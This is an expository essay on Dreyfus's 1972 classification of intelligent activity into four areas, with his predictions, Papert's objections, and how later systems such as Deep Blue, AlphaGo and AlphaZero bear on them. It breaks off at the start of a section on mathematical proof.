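# Dreyfus's Four Areas of Intelligent Activity and His Prediction of Where AI Would Fail

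## The four areas and what Dreyfus expected in each

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, one of the first detailed critics of artificial intelligence, sorted intelligent activity into four areas and predicted how far digital computers would get in each. He thought they could handle activity based only on association, such as memorizing nonsense syllables, and activity whose explicit rules are simple enough to work through completely, such as tic-tac-toe. He expected partial success where the rules are explicit but the possibilities are too many to enumerate, as in chess. He thought computers must fail at everyday activity, such as understanding a sentence in context.

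In the early 1960s Dreyfus was teaching theories of knowledge and perception at MIT, and his students told him that the computer had made those theories obsolete, as Brey recounts in *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001). His brother Stuart worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, and through him RAND hired Dreyfus to assess the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI. RAND released his harsh assessment, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, in 1965 over Newell and Simon's objections, and the book grew out of it. Both drew on phenomenology, a school of philosophy that starts from careful description of how people experience the world and that hardly anyone at the time connected with computers.

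### The programs and the promises

Most AI researchers of those years assumed that intelligence consists in manipulating symbols according to fixed rules, and that a programmer could write the rules down. The machine responds to the form of a symbol and has no access to its meaning. For example, Daniel Bobrow's program STUDENT solved algebra problems stated in English by cutting sentences at cue words and turning the pieces into equations. Because it always treated "times" as multiplication, it turned "the number of times I went to the movies" into "number of" multiplied by "I went to the movies". Dreyfus used the term "discrete techniques" for this general kind of processing, in which the machine applies explicit rules to separate, fully determinate pieces of data.

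Some tasks, such as looking up an address, have an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure that is certain to give the answer. But a 1973 review of the book in The New York Review of Books explained that for most interesting tasks, either no algorithm exists or no machine could finish it in time. If a checkers player has five possible moves at each turn, there are more possible sequences of twenty moves than microseconds in a year. Programmers therefore turned to heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten the search but may miss the best answer.

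Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, begun in 1957, relied on a heuristic called means-ends analysis. The program compared what it had with what it wanted, then looked for an operation that would reduce the difference. Newell and Simon illustrated this with a parent who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, and a car changes distance. The car needs a new battery to start, a repair shop has batteries, and the parent can phone the shop. Newell and Simon also wanted their programs to reproduce the steps of human thought, so they compared the machine's output with transcripts of people thinking aloud. Marvin Minsky's group at MIT dropped that goal and tried to get the results by any method that worked.

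Frank Rosenblatt and others were already building self-organising systems, the forerunners of today's trained networks. The behaviour of these systems comes from numerical weights adjusted on examples, not from rules written by a programmer. Dreyfus set this work aside in one sentence, saying it had produced no interesting results.

The forecasts he was answering were bold. In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics thought had real aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology, he added, would by then take the form of computer programs. In 1965 he gave machines twenty years to be able to do any work a man can do, and in 1967, by Brey's account, Minsky expected the field to reach all its important goals within a generation. The 1972 book quotes three of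 the four ten-year forecasts, leaving out the music, and Dreyfus declared that none had come true. (In an endnote he was more generous about the one on psychology, which he said had come partly true.)

### Four human abilities

Dreyfus was interested in how similar the programs' failures were. A program would do well on simple cases and then stall. He concluded that people get past the points where programs stall by doing something other than searching through alternatives, and he named four abilities that he thought nobody could program.

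Fringe consciousness is the ability to take account of cues without attending to them. In a transcript that Newell and Simon published, a chess player begins by saying, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and then starts working through moves. Dreyfus thought it implausible that the player had noticed this by checking the pieces one after another. He thought the player's marginal awareness of the rest of the board made the area around the undefended piece look worth examining.

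Ambiguity tolerance is the ability to narrow down a meaning as far as the situation requires, without making it exact. "Stay near me" means one distance when a parent says it to a child in a crowd and a much greater one, perhaps a mile, when an astronaut says it to a colleague exploring the moon, but neither listener needs a definition of "near" to understand it.

Dreyfus's example of telling the essential from the inessential comes from a program for logic problems by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw. The program planned a proof by first solving a simplified version of the problem that ignored small changes, such as the order of two symbols. To make this possible, the three researchers had classed eight of the twelve permitted operations as essential and four as inessential. Dreyfus pointed out that this sorting was the part that took insight, and that the researchers had done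 it before the program ran.

Perspicuous grouping is the ability to recognise a thing by its likeness to a typical case when no list of features covers every case. Members of a family, for example, can look alike even though one has the family build, another the eyes and a third the walk. Dreyfus regarded this ability as a combination of the other three.

All four abilities depend on what Dreyfus called the situation, the context of purposes and background in which things already appear relevant or irrelevant. It is less clear what kind of thing the abilities are. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books objected that telling the essential from the inessential is a large part of solving a hard problem, not a special method for doing so. Saying that a machine can't do it therefore only repeats that the machine can't solve the problem. The reviewer added that noticing the undefended Rook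 may well be a distinctive experience, but that nothing shows a machine would need to have it. This is a serious objection to using the abilities to explain why programs fail. They hold up better as descriptions of what certain tasks require, and a forecast about those tasks can be right or wrong regardless of whether the explanation is correct.

### The table, column by column

Dreyfus classified intelligent activities to determine how far each kind depends on the four abilities. The table below condenses his, except for the last row, which comes from the text that introduces his table.

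| | I. Associationistic | II. Simple-formal | III. Complex-formal | IV. Nonformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning and situation | Irrelevant | Meanings fully explicit and the same in every situation | In principle as in II; in practice dependent on the situation inside the system | Essential, and not explicit |
| How people acquire the skill | Innate, or by repetition | By rule | By rule and practice | From clear examples |
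| Games | Geography | Nim, tic-tac-toe | Chess, Go | Riddles |
| Problems | Mazes (trial and error) | Combinatorial problems | Complex combinatorial problems (planning) | Open-structured problems (insight) |
| Language or proof | Word-by-word translation | Theorems with a mechanical proof procedure | Theorems without one | Translation of natural language in context |
| Pattern recognition | Response to rigid patterns | Simple rigid patterns, such as a typed page | Complex patterns in noise | Varied and distorted patterns |
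| Kind of program | Decision tree, list search, template | Algorithm | Search-pruning heuristics | None |
| Expected success | Yes | Yes | Partial | No |

Tasks in the associationistic area (Area I) don't depend on meaning. The purest case Dreyfus found was EPAM, Edward Feigenbaum's simulation of people memorising pairs of nonsense syllables. An experimenter could replace the syllables "DAX" and "JIR" with a red light and a green light, and the learner's task would be the same. The game of Geography, in which each player names a country beginning with the last letter of the previous one, only requires searching a list. A mechanical dictionary, which replaces words one at a time, works in much the same way.

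The simple-formal area (Area II) contains problems that Dreyfus described as completely formalised and completely calculable. Nim shows what he meant. Two players face several heaps of objects and take turns removing any number from a single heap, and in the usual version whoever takes the last object wins. Suppose the heaps hold 3, 4 and 5. Write the numbers in binary and combine them by exclusive-or, which puts a 1 under every column with an odd number of 1s and a 0 under the rest:

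```
3  =  011
4  =  100
5  =  101
------------
      010  =  2
```

A player who has to move when this result is zero will lose against correct play. Every move changes exactly one heap, so it makes the result nonzero, and from any nonzero result some move makes it zero again. The result is also zero when no objects are left, so the player who keeps returning it to zero takes the last object.

Here the result is 2, so the player to move can win. To find the winning move, the player chooses a heap with a 1 in the same column as the leading 1 of the result, then combines that heap with the result. Only the heap of 3 qualifies, and 3 combined with 2 gives 1. The player therefore cuts the heap of 3 down to 1, leaving 1, 4 and 5, which combine to zero. This is the only winning move among the twelve legal ones. The method finds it without checking the other eleven, and works just as well for heaps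 of a million.

A computer can solve tic-tac-toe by counting out, the other technique Dreyfus listed for this area. The nine squares can be filled in at most 362,880 orders, few enough for a computer to check easily.

Dreyfus considered heuristics a handicap in this area. Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist, which used heuristics, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the standard treatise on logic, while a program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 in under five minutes without them. Dreyfus thought AI's only unqualified successes had been in this area, and he expected further successes here.

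Games in the complex-formal area (Area III) have rules as explicit as those of nim, but the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of elements, so a program has to prune its search. In chess, nothing outside the board affects the game, but the significance of each piece depends on the others. Dreyfus's 1965 example was whether a piece is in danger, which depends on what attacks and defends it, as well as on who is ahead and what stage the game has reached.

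The table's word for chess and Go, "uncomputable", is loose because chess is finite, and a machine with unlimited time could play it out to the end. The same column includes theorems for which no mechanical proof procedure exists, however much time is available. Dreyfus called this area the hardest to define.

Dreyfus therefore hedged his forecast for this area. How far heuristics could go was "an empirical question", he wrote, though he was sure they would run into difficulties sooner or later, because good heuristics came from watching people, who draw on the four abilities when they use them. He suggested partial remedies, including a rough first pass over the whole chessboard and a stock of long-range objectives for the program to choose from. He had more hope for people and machines working together. He thought a chess player who picked out the interesting part of the board and left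 a machine to count out the moves would be a formidable opponent. He also cited a program called Semi-Automated Mathematics, which had recently solved an open problem in lattice theory, a branch of algebra, while a mathematician guided it by adding axioms and deleting formulas that led nowhere.

The nonformal area (Area IV) covers everyday activity that is regular but not governed by rules. It includes riddles, which have no definite set of legal moves, and open-structured problems, in which one has to work out what is relevant before calculating anything. People learn such skills from examples and then use them without consulting rules. Dreyfus entered "None" under "kind of program" for this area because he argued that a machine without a sense of the overall situation would have to store an infinity of facts.

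Dreyfus held it impossible in principle "to use discrete techniques to reproduce directly adult behavior" in Area IV, which leaves room for machines of some other design. But he did intend the claim to be testable. Paul Armer, a computer scientist at RAND, had asked for milestones, meaning clearly defined tasks that only humans could do at the time but that machines might one day manage. In an endnote, Dreyfus offered the activities of Area IV as such tasks.

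### What the classification was for

Researchers at the time divided their field into game playing, problem solving, language translation and pattern recognition. These subjects roughly match the rows of the table, and each spans several areas. Good results at the left end of a row therefore gave no reason to expect good results at the right end.

Translation was the most expensive case. A mechanical dictionary belongs in Area I and proper translation in Area IV. Dreyfus noted that in the ten years after the first mechanical dictionary, five US government agencies spent about $20 million trying to get from such dictionaries to proper translation. In 1966, a report distributed by the National Academy of Sciences found no prospect of useful machine translation. Feigenbaum made a similar leap on a smaller scale when he called the learning of nonsense syllables a simplified case of verbal learning.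 Dreyfus answered that this was not language learning at all, since psychologists had introduced nonsense syllables to keep meaning out.

Dreyfus's neatest demonstration was to add area numbers to a sentence by Newell, Shaw and Simon. They wrote that they had devised the Logic Theorist to learn how it is possible to solve difficult problems, and they gave four examples. Dreyfus put chess in Area III, proving theorems in II or III, discovering scientific laws from data in both III and IV, and understanding English prose in IV alone. The Logic Theorist had proved some theorems in elementary logic, which was evidence only about the easier part of theorem proving. Extending that evidence to harder theorems and the other three examples required the assumption, which Armer had made explicit, that all intelligent behaviour is of the same general type.

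Dreyfus also worried that, because Area III is formal, a programmer who got stuck there would naturally copy what good human players do, such as sizing up a position at a glance, without realising that this was a technique from Area IV.

Dreyfus was also uneasy about numbering the areas from I to IV, because the order makes the nonformal area look like the next step up in complexity after chess, which a bigger machine would reach in time. He considered the nonformal area "more primitive" than the formal ones. It comes first in evolution, in a child's life, and in experience, as natural language comes before mathematics. If he was right, a research programme that had begun with logic and board games was not partway to everyday understanding.

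The 1965 paper ordered the areas differently, with the associationistic area first, the nonformal second, and the two formal areas last. This order arguably fits Dreyfus's point about primitiveness better than the later one. His forecast was nearly the same. He expected success in the associationistic and simple-formal areas, none in the nonformal area, and success "to only a small extent" in the complex-formal area, which he described in 1972 as "partially programmable". He was less settled on the number of human abilities. The paper's summary lists three, including telling the essential from the inessential, which it calls "essence/accident discrimination". The body counts four and treats perspicuous grouping as derived from the others.

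Checkers is the only game that Dreyfus moved from one area to another. In 1965 he classed it with nim as simple-formal because Arthur Samuel's checkers program limited the depth of its search but did not prune branches by heuristics. He noted, however, that checkers was an exception to the principle that people learn simple-formal activities by rule. In the 1972 table he replaced it with tic-tac-toe, and he cited Samuel's program as a case where heuristics work to some extent in Area III. He had allowed in 1965 that the difference between the two formal areas "need not be absolute", but he never said anything similar about the boundary around the nonformal area.

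## Why he thought the nonformal area was out of reach

Dreyfus made his case against computers in everyday activity in about ten pages of the 1972 book, on either side of the table. In them Dreyfus tried to show that his opponents' assumption, that formal rules for intelligent behaviour must exist, undermines itself. His argument comes down to six premises:

1. In nonformal activity, what is relevant depends on the situation, and the situation is not explicit.
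2. A digital computer uses discrete techniques, which apply rules to determinate data.
3. Which rule applies to an item depends on the context.
4. A computer can recognise the context only by applying another rule to other items, and which rule applies to those depends on a wider context. This starts a regress.
5. Nothing stops the regress. No word or object has the same significance in every context, and no programmer can write down everything that might matter.
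6. People escape the regress because their bodies, needs and upbringing always place them in a situation already.

Dreyfus concluded, with some important qualifications, that nobody could program a digital computer to do what adults do in Area IV. The first five premises lead to this conclusion, but without the sixth, they would also seem to prove that people can't understand each other.

### Facts that might matter

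The best illustration of the first premise is the 1965 paper's example of a machine that bets on horses. A bettor can usually get by with the horse's age, jockey and past performance, and Dreyfus allowed that a machine with only these facts might beat the average handicapper. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and occasionally such a fact decides the race. A machine that checks every possibility of this kind never finishes, and one that systematically leaves some out will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Picking extra factors at random doesn't help, because the machine would need a list to pick from. Someone could draw up such a list for chess, where a finite set of concepts fixes every possible position, but nobody can do so for a racetrack.

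Seymour Papert, who ran an AI laboratory at MIT with Minsky, wrote a long and angry reply to the 1965 paper and the articles that followed it, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He pointed out that people leave out factors too. Any bettor who isn't superhumanly quick and well informed will sometimes do worse than another bettor. Papert accused Dreyfus of using "intelligence" to mean something infallible when he argued that machines couldn't have it, but ordinary intelligence when he criticised actual programs.

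Papert was right about the bet as Dreyfus described it. A machine that sometimes misses the decisive fact may still bet as well as anyone at the track. Dreyfus still has a narrower point about noticing. A bettor who happens to overhear the quarrel sees at once that it matters, without ever having listed quarrels as something to consider. If machines can't do that, the first premise is a real obstacle for them, but one would have to measure how often they fail at it compared with people.

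### The knife and the regress

In the 1972 book Dreyfus used a knife to show how the regress starts. To interpret a knife, or a remark about one, a program has to determine whether the context is domestic, medical or combative. In a domestic context a knife normally has to do with a meal, so the program can interpret the remark as being about food rather than aggression. But the program can recognise a domestic context only from features such as a table, and a table is a sign of domestic life only if the program has already ruled out an operating table. To do that it needs other features, which it has to interpret in a still broader context.

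Dreyfus accepted that the machine's circuits end the regress at the lowest level, since they carry out rules without needing further instructions. He agreed that a program can take in digitised sound waves or the dots of a television picture without any rule for recognising them. But his regress runs upwards, from the dots to the table, from the table to the room, and from the room to what the people in it are doing.

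Dreyfus considered two ways to end the regress of contexts. The first was that some things might have a fixed significance everywhere, so that a program could use them to switch to the right context. In his example, a red spot on a female stickleback always means mating time to the male. He found nothing that works this way for adult human beings. The second was for the programmer to write out a hierarchy of contexts by hand, relying on a human sense of what generally matters. But any fact can become important in some situation, so the programmer would have to spell out everything that people take for granted, and would again face an endless list, as in the racetrack example.

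Papert's most effective objection applies to this part of the argument. In 1965 Dreyfus had described the problem as a circle. The words of a sentence determine its context and the context determines the words, so a computer would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert answered with two equations:

```
x + y = 101
x - y =  99
```

Adding these equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1, although by the same reasoning nobody could solve them, because x depends on y and y depends on x. Mutual dependence is therefore no logical barrier. In principle, the meanings of "knife", "plate" and "pass me" could be worked out together in the same way, without first establishing a wider context. Dreyfus could still reply that somebody has to write the equations. These two contain everything relevant to x and y, whereas in a conversation it is unclear what else is relevant. Papert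 granted that calculations with many mutually dependent quantities raise deep mathematical problems, but he didn't think Dreyfus had said anything about them.

He also used the name "unthinkable fallacy" for moving from "I can't think of a procedure" to "there is no procedure". For example, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking the items one by one, though people don't search a telephone directory that way. The failure of one algorithm doesn't show that others will fail. The fifth premise is open to the same complaint, since Dreyfus rejected each way he could think of to stop the regress and concluded that nothing would stop it. In a new introduction to the book, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) conceded that nobody had proved AI based on rules and facts to be impossible. He now argued that it had reached a dead end and that there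 was no reason to think it could ever succeed.

### Bodies and needs

According to Dreyfus, people avoid getting stuck because they carry a sense of the situation over from the moment before and update it as things happen. They never start with meaningless items that they then have to place in a context. Someone who has just sat down to dinner doesn't have to work out what the knife is for. What counts as the situation depends on people's purposes, which depend on their bodies and needs, and culture shapes how they understand those needs.

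Dreyfus had argued in 1965 that a programmer can't simply enter people's needs as data, because people often begin with only a vague feeling that something is wrong and find out what they needed when some action relieves it. A planning program requires a precise goal to tell the essential from the inessential. If the programmer doesn't supply one, a higher-level program has to, and that program requires a goal as well.

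Papert rejected this kind of evidence altogether. He argued that what it feels like to be a person doesn't show how a machine must work to get the same result. He thought it didn't even show much about the brain, since he could see a clear blue sky without any sign of the separate points of his retina. This is a good objection, because the sense of already being in a situation may come from a great deal of processing that nobody notices. Dreyfus also claimed less here than he seemed to. He wrote that there was "no reason to suppose" that a machine could get access to the human world by means other than human bodies and needs, which puts the burden of proof on his opponents but doesn't prove them wrong.

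### What he ruled out

Dreyfus worded his conclusion carefully. He denied that discrete techniques could "reproduce directly adult behavior" in Area IV, which left open whether they could reproduce it indirectly or reproduce the behavior of children.

The word "directly" excludes simulations of the brain's physics. Dreyfus accepted that the nervous system obeys the laws of physics and chemistry, that equations could describe it, and that a digital computer with enough memory and time could solve them. He therefore thought human behaviour could always be "indirectly reproduced" on a digital machine. This is a large concession, because he saw no barrier in digital computation as such.

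He set the possibility aside for two reasons. First, it wasn't what AI researchers were claiming. Planets don't solve equations as they go round the sun, even though equations describe their motion. In the same way, a computer simulating a diner's brain would process information about chemicals, whereas AI researchers wanted a program that processed information about knives.

His second reason was practical. In 1965 he had pointed out that nobody knew the equations describing the brain, and that solving even the simplest of them would take far too long. In 1972 he added a physical limit calculated by H. J. Bremermann, that no system can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass. By Bremermann's figures, a computer as heavy as the earth could process about 4 × 10^91 bits in a billion years. Dreyfus thought this limit might make brain simulation physically impossible.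 The argument is weak because the limit also applies to living systems, and a brain works within it at a mass of about a kilogram and a half. Bremermann's own point was about searches that grow exponentially.

Dreyfus was attacking attempts to program fully formed adult intelligence, which he called "Athene-like" after the goddess who sprang full-grown from her father's head. He considered whether a computer could instead begin with a few fixed responses, as infants do, and learn the rest, but he said this question went beyond the psychology and computer techniques of the time. He cited the psychologist Jean Piaget, whose work suggested to him that learning requires the same abilities as mature intelligence, so a machine that started as a child might be no easier to build. He gave the matter only one paragraph, but it deserved much more, because in his own table people learn the skills of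 Area IV from examples.

Near the end of the book, Dreyfus qualifies his claim further, calling the human way of being in a situation "unprogrammable in principle using presently conceivable techniques". The wording is odd because something impossible in principle stays impossible, whereas people may conceive of new techniques at any time. If we take "presently conceivable techniques" seriously, the argument covers only the programming methods of about 1972.

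Dreyfus's forecast went beyond the techniques he had examined. He called Area IV "totally intractable" for digital computers and put his long-term hopes in "nondigital automata". If a digital computer succeeded in Area IV by some new technique, his forecast would be wrong even if all his arguments about the older techniques were right.

### Networks without written rules

Trained networks are the obvious candidate for handling context without a separate rule for it. They run on digital computers, so their arithmetic is discrete, but the programmer's rules cover only how to combine the numbers and adjust the weights. In the simplest kind of training, the computer compares the network's output for each of a great many examples with the correct answer and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes a rule about what knives mean in kitchens. The words around "knife" can affect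 the result in the same calculation as the word itself, so no separate rule has to establish the context first.

This challenges the second premise, that a computer applies rules to determinate data. The premise has two possible meanings. If the rules are those of arithmetic, the premise is true of networks, but no regress follows, because addition and multiplication work the same way in every context. If the rules are about knives and kitchens, a regress may follow, but the premise is false of networks. The argument works only if the premise changes meaning partway through. Dreyfus himself had drawn a very similar distinction between a computer's calculations about brain chemistry and the thinking that the brain does.

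Papert came close to the same point in 1968. He imagined a sealed computer sorting cubes into two stacks. An observer could describe its criterion roughly but might never get it exactly, because the program consists of low-level machine instructions and contains no statements like "if six edges are visible". Papert joked that such an observer might conclude that "computers cannot be simulated by programs". So a program may be able to reproduce people's use of a word even if nobody can state the rules behind it.

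In the 1992 introduction, Dreyfus agreed that a computer running a trained network is not the kind of symbol-manipulating system he had been attacking. He was delighted with networks because they supported his view that a skill doesn't require a theory of the subject. But he thought the old problem would come back in a new form.

### What counts as the same type

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus set out the new form of the argument in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988). A useful network has to generalise, which means giving the right output for new inputs of the same type as its examples. They argued that the examples alone can't settle what counts as the same type, just as the start of a number series can't settle how to continue it. After 2, 4, 8, one can go on with 16 by doubling, or with 14 by adding 2, then 4, then 6. People mostly agree on which answers are reasonable. A designer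 can build a network that only considers certain generalisations, but then the designer has supplied the common sense, and only for one context. To make humanlike associations from its own experience, they argued, a network would have to "share our needs, desires, and emotions and have a humanlike body".

In 1992 Dreyfus extended the point to networks that learn by trial and error from a reward. He argued that the rules of a game determine what counts as a reward, but no simple rule does so in ordinary life, where people rely on their needs and emotions to sense whether they are acting appropriately.

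He also extended the regress argument to machines that learn from statistics. In one example, a baseball manager with a computer full of statistics replaces batter A with batter B, who hits a home run. The owner complains that B had the lower batting average. The manager answers that B does better in day games, and this was a day game. The owner replies that B does worse against left-handed pitchers, and the pitcher was left-handed. Adding more facts doesn't settle which ones are relevant. A program could gather statistics on relevance, but some features matter only in combination, and just thirty yes-or-no features have over a billion combinations.

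Dreyfus suspected that the brain does something vaguely like this, on a scale "far beyond current or foreseeable computers". This objection is much weaker than his 1972 regress argument, because it depends partly on how large computers can get.

His best-known illustration is about tanks. As he told it, the army trained a network to tell photographs of a forest with tanks from photographs of the forest without them. It succeeded, even on photographs held back from training, but failed on new photographs taken later. Someone then noticed that the original pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

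Dreyfus told this as fact and gave no source. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, an article from the same year, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) called it a "legend" and, as *Detecting Tanks* points out, also gave no source. Another investigation, *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, concludes that it "probably never happened". The computer scientist Ed Fredkin said that the story came from him. In an email quoted in *machine learning and unintended consequences*, he recalled a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on training a network to detect tanks. He said he stood up afterwards and suggested that the network had only learned to tell a sunny day from a cloudy one. If he remembered correctly, the weather explanation began as a guess from the audience, and the second set of photographs may be a later embellishment.

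A network could certainly make the mistake of sorting the photographs by weather instead of by tanks, but this wouldn't show that it needs a body. The researchers could have avoided the problem by photographing the forest with and without tanks in the same weather. A person given the two piles of photographs with no explanation might well have sorted them by weather too.

The brothers saw no theoretical reason why networks couldn't succeed in an isolated domain such as chess, where biological needs play little or no part. Their claim that everyday activity requires a human body and human needs is testable. If they were right, a network without them should go wrong on everyday cases that differ from its training examples, and in ways that people would not. If it handles new riddles, sentences and pictures about as well as people do, then a machine can do without the body and the needs, at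 least as far as behaviour goes. Papert's point about the racetrack applies here too, so the fair comparison is with ordinary people, who also miss things. Dreyfus argued that whoever chooses a network's examples is supplying its intelligence. That may affect who deserves the credit for a success, but his forecast was about what digital computers would be able to do.

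## The complex-formal area: chess, Go and mathematical proof

Chess doesn't depend on a player's body or upbringing, and its rules define the game completely. Dreyfus still expected computers to have only partial success at it, because there are so many possible moves. Papert accepted 30 as a plausible average for the number of legal moves in a chess position. At that average, a program that looks six moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, faces 30^6, or 729 million, sequences. For checkers he put the average at 7, which gives 117,649. Looking two moves further multiplies the chess total by 900.

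A program therefore needs heuristics, and Dreyfus thought that good ones drew on the four human abilities. Newell had suggested that a chess machine should only rarely consider sacrificing its queen. Dreyfus replied that it should do so when a sacrifice is relevant, and that recognizing when requires a sense of the whole position. Richard Greenblatt's program MacHack once examined 26,000 alternatives in fifteen minutes in a difficult tournament position, while a human player considers 100 or perhaps 200. Dreyfus attributed the difference to fringe consciousness.

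Dreyfus had some evidence from psychology. The Dutch chess master and psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed players a position for three to seven seconds and asked them to reproduce it. Grandmasters reproduced it perfectly, and weaker players did worse. This suggests that masters see a position as an organised whole, though it doesn't show that a machine must do the same.

Dreyfus treated the question of how far heuristics could go as an empirical one, and the results by 1972 favored his view. No computer was close to winning the chess championship, and none had proved an interesting theorem on its own. One reviewer had celebrated a program's proof that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, saying that the greatest mathematicians had missed this proof for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that it was already credited to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

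But a program can also skip moves without guessing. Suppose it has found a move that keeps the game level and is examining a second. If the first reply it tries wins a rook for the opponent, the program can drop the second move at once, because the remaining replies can't make that move any better. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, always gives the same result as the full search. If the program tries the best moves first, a six-move search in chess examines 53,999 final positions instead of 729 million. Heuristics help by suggesting which moves to try first, but a bad suggestion only slows the search. Dreyfus's argument applies to heuristics that discard moves for good, and chess programs could do a great deal without them.

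### Which side of the border checkers is on

Papert argued that Dreyfus had found only a difference of degree between chess and checkers. In principle, a machine could play either game perfectly by working through every sequence of moves to the end, but no real machine could do this in 1968. By Papert's figures, the computation needed to look six moves ahead in chess would let a checkers program look a little over ten moves ahead.

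In the 1965 paper, which put checkers in the simple-formal area, Dreyfus wrote that a program could explore "all possibilities" up to twenty moves ahead. Papert pointed out that this was absurd, since even with five options a turn, a computer could need years to choose a single move. In the 1972 book, Dreyfus changed this to "all plausible moves". The change was a concession, since identifying plausible moves takes a heuristic, and it fits with his moving checkers out of the simple-formal area.

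In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta solved checkers, proving that the game ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The team's computers worked out the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start of the game until the lines needed for the proof reached those positions. They did this without visiting most of the roughly 5 × 10^20 possible positions. So checkers now meets Dreyfus's description of a game that can be calculated out completely, although its rules haven't changed since 1972.

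Papert was right that the border between the two formal areas depends on the machines and methods available. Dreyfus came close to agreeing when he wrote that a difference in degree becomes "in practice" a difference in kind. Chess is still in the complex-formal area because nobody has solved it, but a program can beat everyone at chess without solving it.

### The 1967 game

In 1967 Papert arranged a game between the chess program MacHack and Dreyfus, who called himself a rank amateur. Dreyfus lost. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with only a phrase from Dreyfus's 1965 paper as comment, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time and had predicted nothing. Papert asked whether Dreyfus would have written the phrase if he had known that a strong program was about to appear.

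In 1997 Newsweek reported that Dreyfus had said no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can’t do (but we might do with it)*, traced this story to his report of a 1960 game in which a ten-year-old beginner beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 35 moves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett also said more than once that Dreyfus had ruled out good computer chess. Dreyfus answered him on television the day after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, saying he had held from the beginning that computers could in principle play world-champion chess, because it is a formal game.

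Martin and Williams find that the 1965 paper supports Dreyfus. In it, he says that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit, and he counts chess among such problems. This is a very small concession, because being solvable in principle sets no limit on the machine's time. Dreyfus was much more pessimistic about what would happen in practice. In the paper's summary, which Papert quotes, he says that significant developments in both the complex-formal and the nonformal area "must await computers of an entirely different sort". In 1972 he reported that MacHack had lost all its tournament games for two years, and called this "just what one would expect" given the limitations of digital computers. So he never said that computers would never play good chess, but he did expect digital computers to stop well short of championship level.

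### Deep Blue

Deep Blue, a digital computer with special chess chips, beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. It could examine about 200 million positions a second. It scored each position by adding up features that its designers had chosen with help from grandmasters, such as the safety of the king. This was close to the approach that Dreyfus had expected to run into trouble. The scoring rules were crude compared with a grandmaster's judgement, but combined with so much search they were good enough to win.

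Martin and Williams think that speed is only part of the explanation. They read Dreyfus as ruling out three ways a program could play chess. Following every line to the end is not feasible, nobody has found a shortcut like the one for nim, and Dreyfus thought that combining heuristics with a limited search would fail because experts can't state what they know as rules. But Deep Blue also had a store of 700,000 past grandmaster games. When a position matched one in the store, the program gave a bonus to moves that strong players had chosen often and with good results. Sometimes it played such a move without searching. It could therefore use the experts' skill without anyone stating it as rules.

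This is a gap in Dreyfus's argument, although it probably explains less of the 1997 result than Martin and Williams suggest. The stored games could help Deep Blue only while play followed a known sequence of moves. After that, it had to rely on its search and scoring rules.

### Go and learned evaluation

Go supported Dreyfus's argument better than chess did. A typical position offers around 250 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead means considering about 244 trillion sequences. Nobody managed to write a good rule for scoring a position. For decades the best programs lost to good amateurs, as one would expect from his argument.

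AlphaGo, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016. It combined search with trained networks. One network had learned from the games of strong human players to estimate which moves were worth considering. Another had learned from games the program played against itself to estimate who would win from a given position. The search mostly explored moves that the first network rated highly.

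AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned without any human games, starting with the rules and random play. A search guided by a network usually finds a better move than the network alone, so the program adjusted the network to match the search's choices, which improved the next search. It also adjusted the network to predict the winner of each game. In a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 70 million. Critics objected that Stockfish had played under poor conditions, but in a later match of 1,000 games AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

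Dreyfus wrote in 1972 that chess programs needed something like "the master's way of seeing the board as having promising and threatening areas". AlphaZero's network serves that purpose on a digital computer. It takes in the whole board and indicates where to look, and nobody wrote rules for what makes an area promising. Dreyfus was right that this ability was worth having, but he doubted that a digital computer could have it because he thought the programmer would be stuck "applying determinate rules to a blur".

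Dreyfus could point out that 80,000 positions a second is still far more than any person considers. In 2024, however, DeepMind researchers trained a network that chose chess moves without search and reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people. Search played a part in its training, because it learned from Stockfish's evaluations, but while playing it did nothing that Dreyfus would have called counting out.

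His forecast that a chess player helped by a machine would be formidable held up well for a while. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were skilled at deciding which lines their programs should examine more deeply, which is close to the division of labour Dreyfus described. But the programs kept improving, and today a grandmaster who overrules a top program in an ordinary game is usually making a mistake. Dreyfus didn't foresee that programs would also take over the job of choosing which lines to examine.

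### Proofs

Dreyfus's other test was mathematical proof, where the decisive results are very recent. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a rescaled grid does better, with n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. As n grows, the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero. He conjectured that the exponent approaches 1 even for the best arrangements, so none could beat the grid by much.

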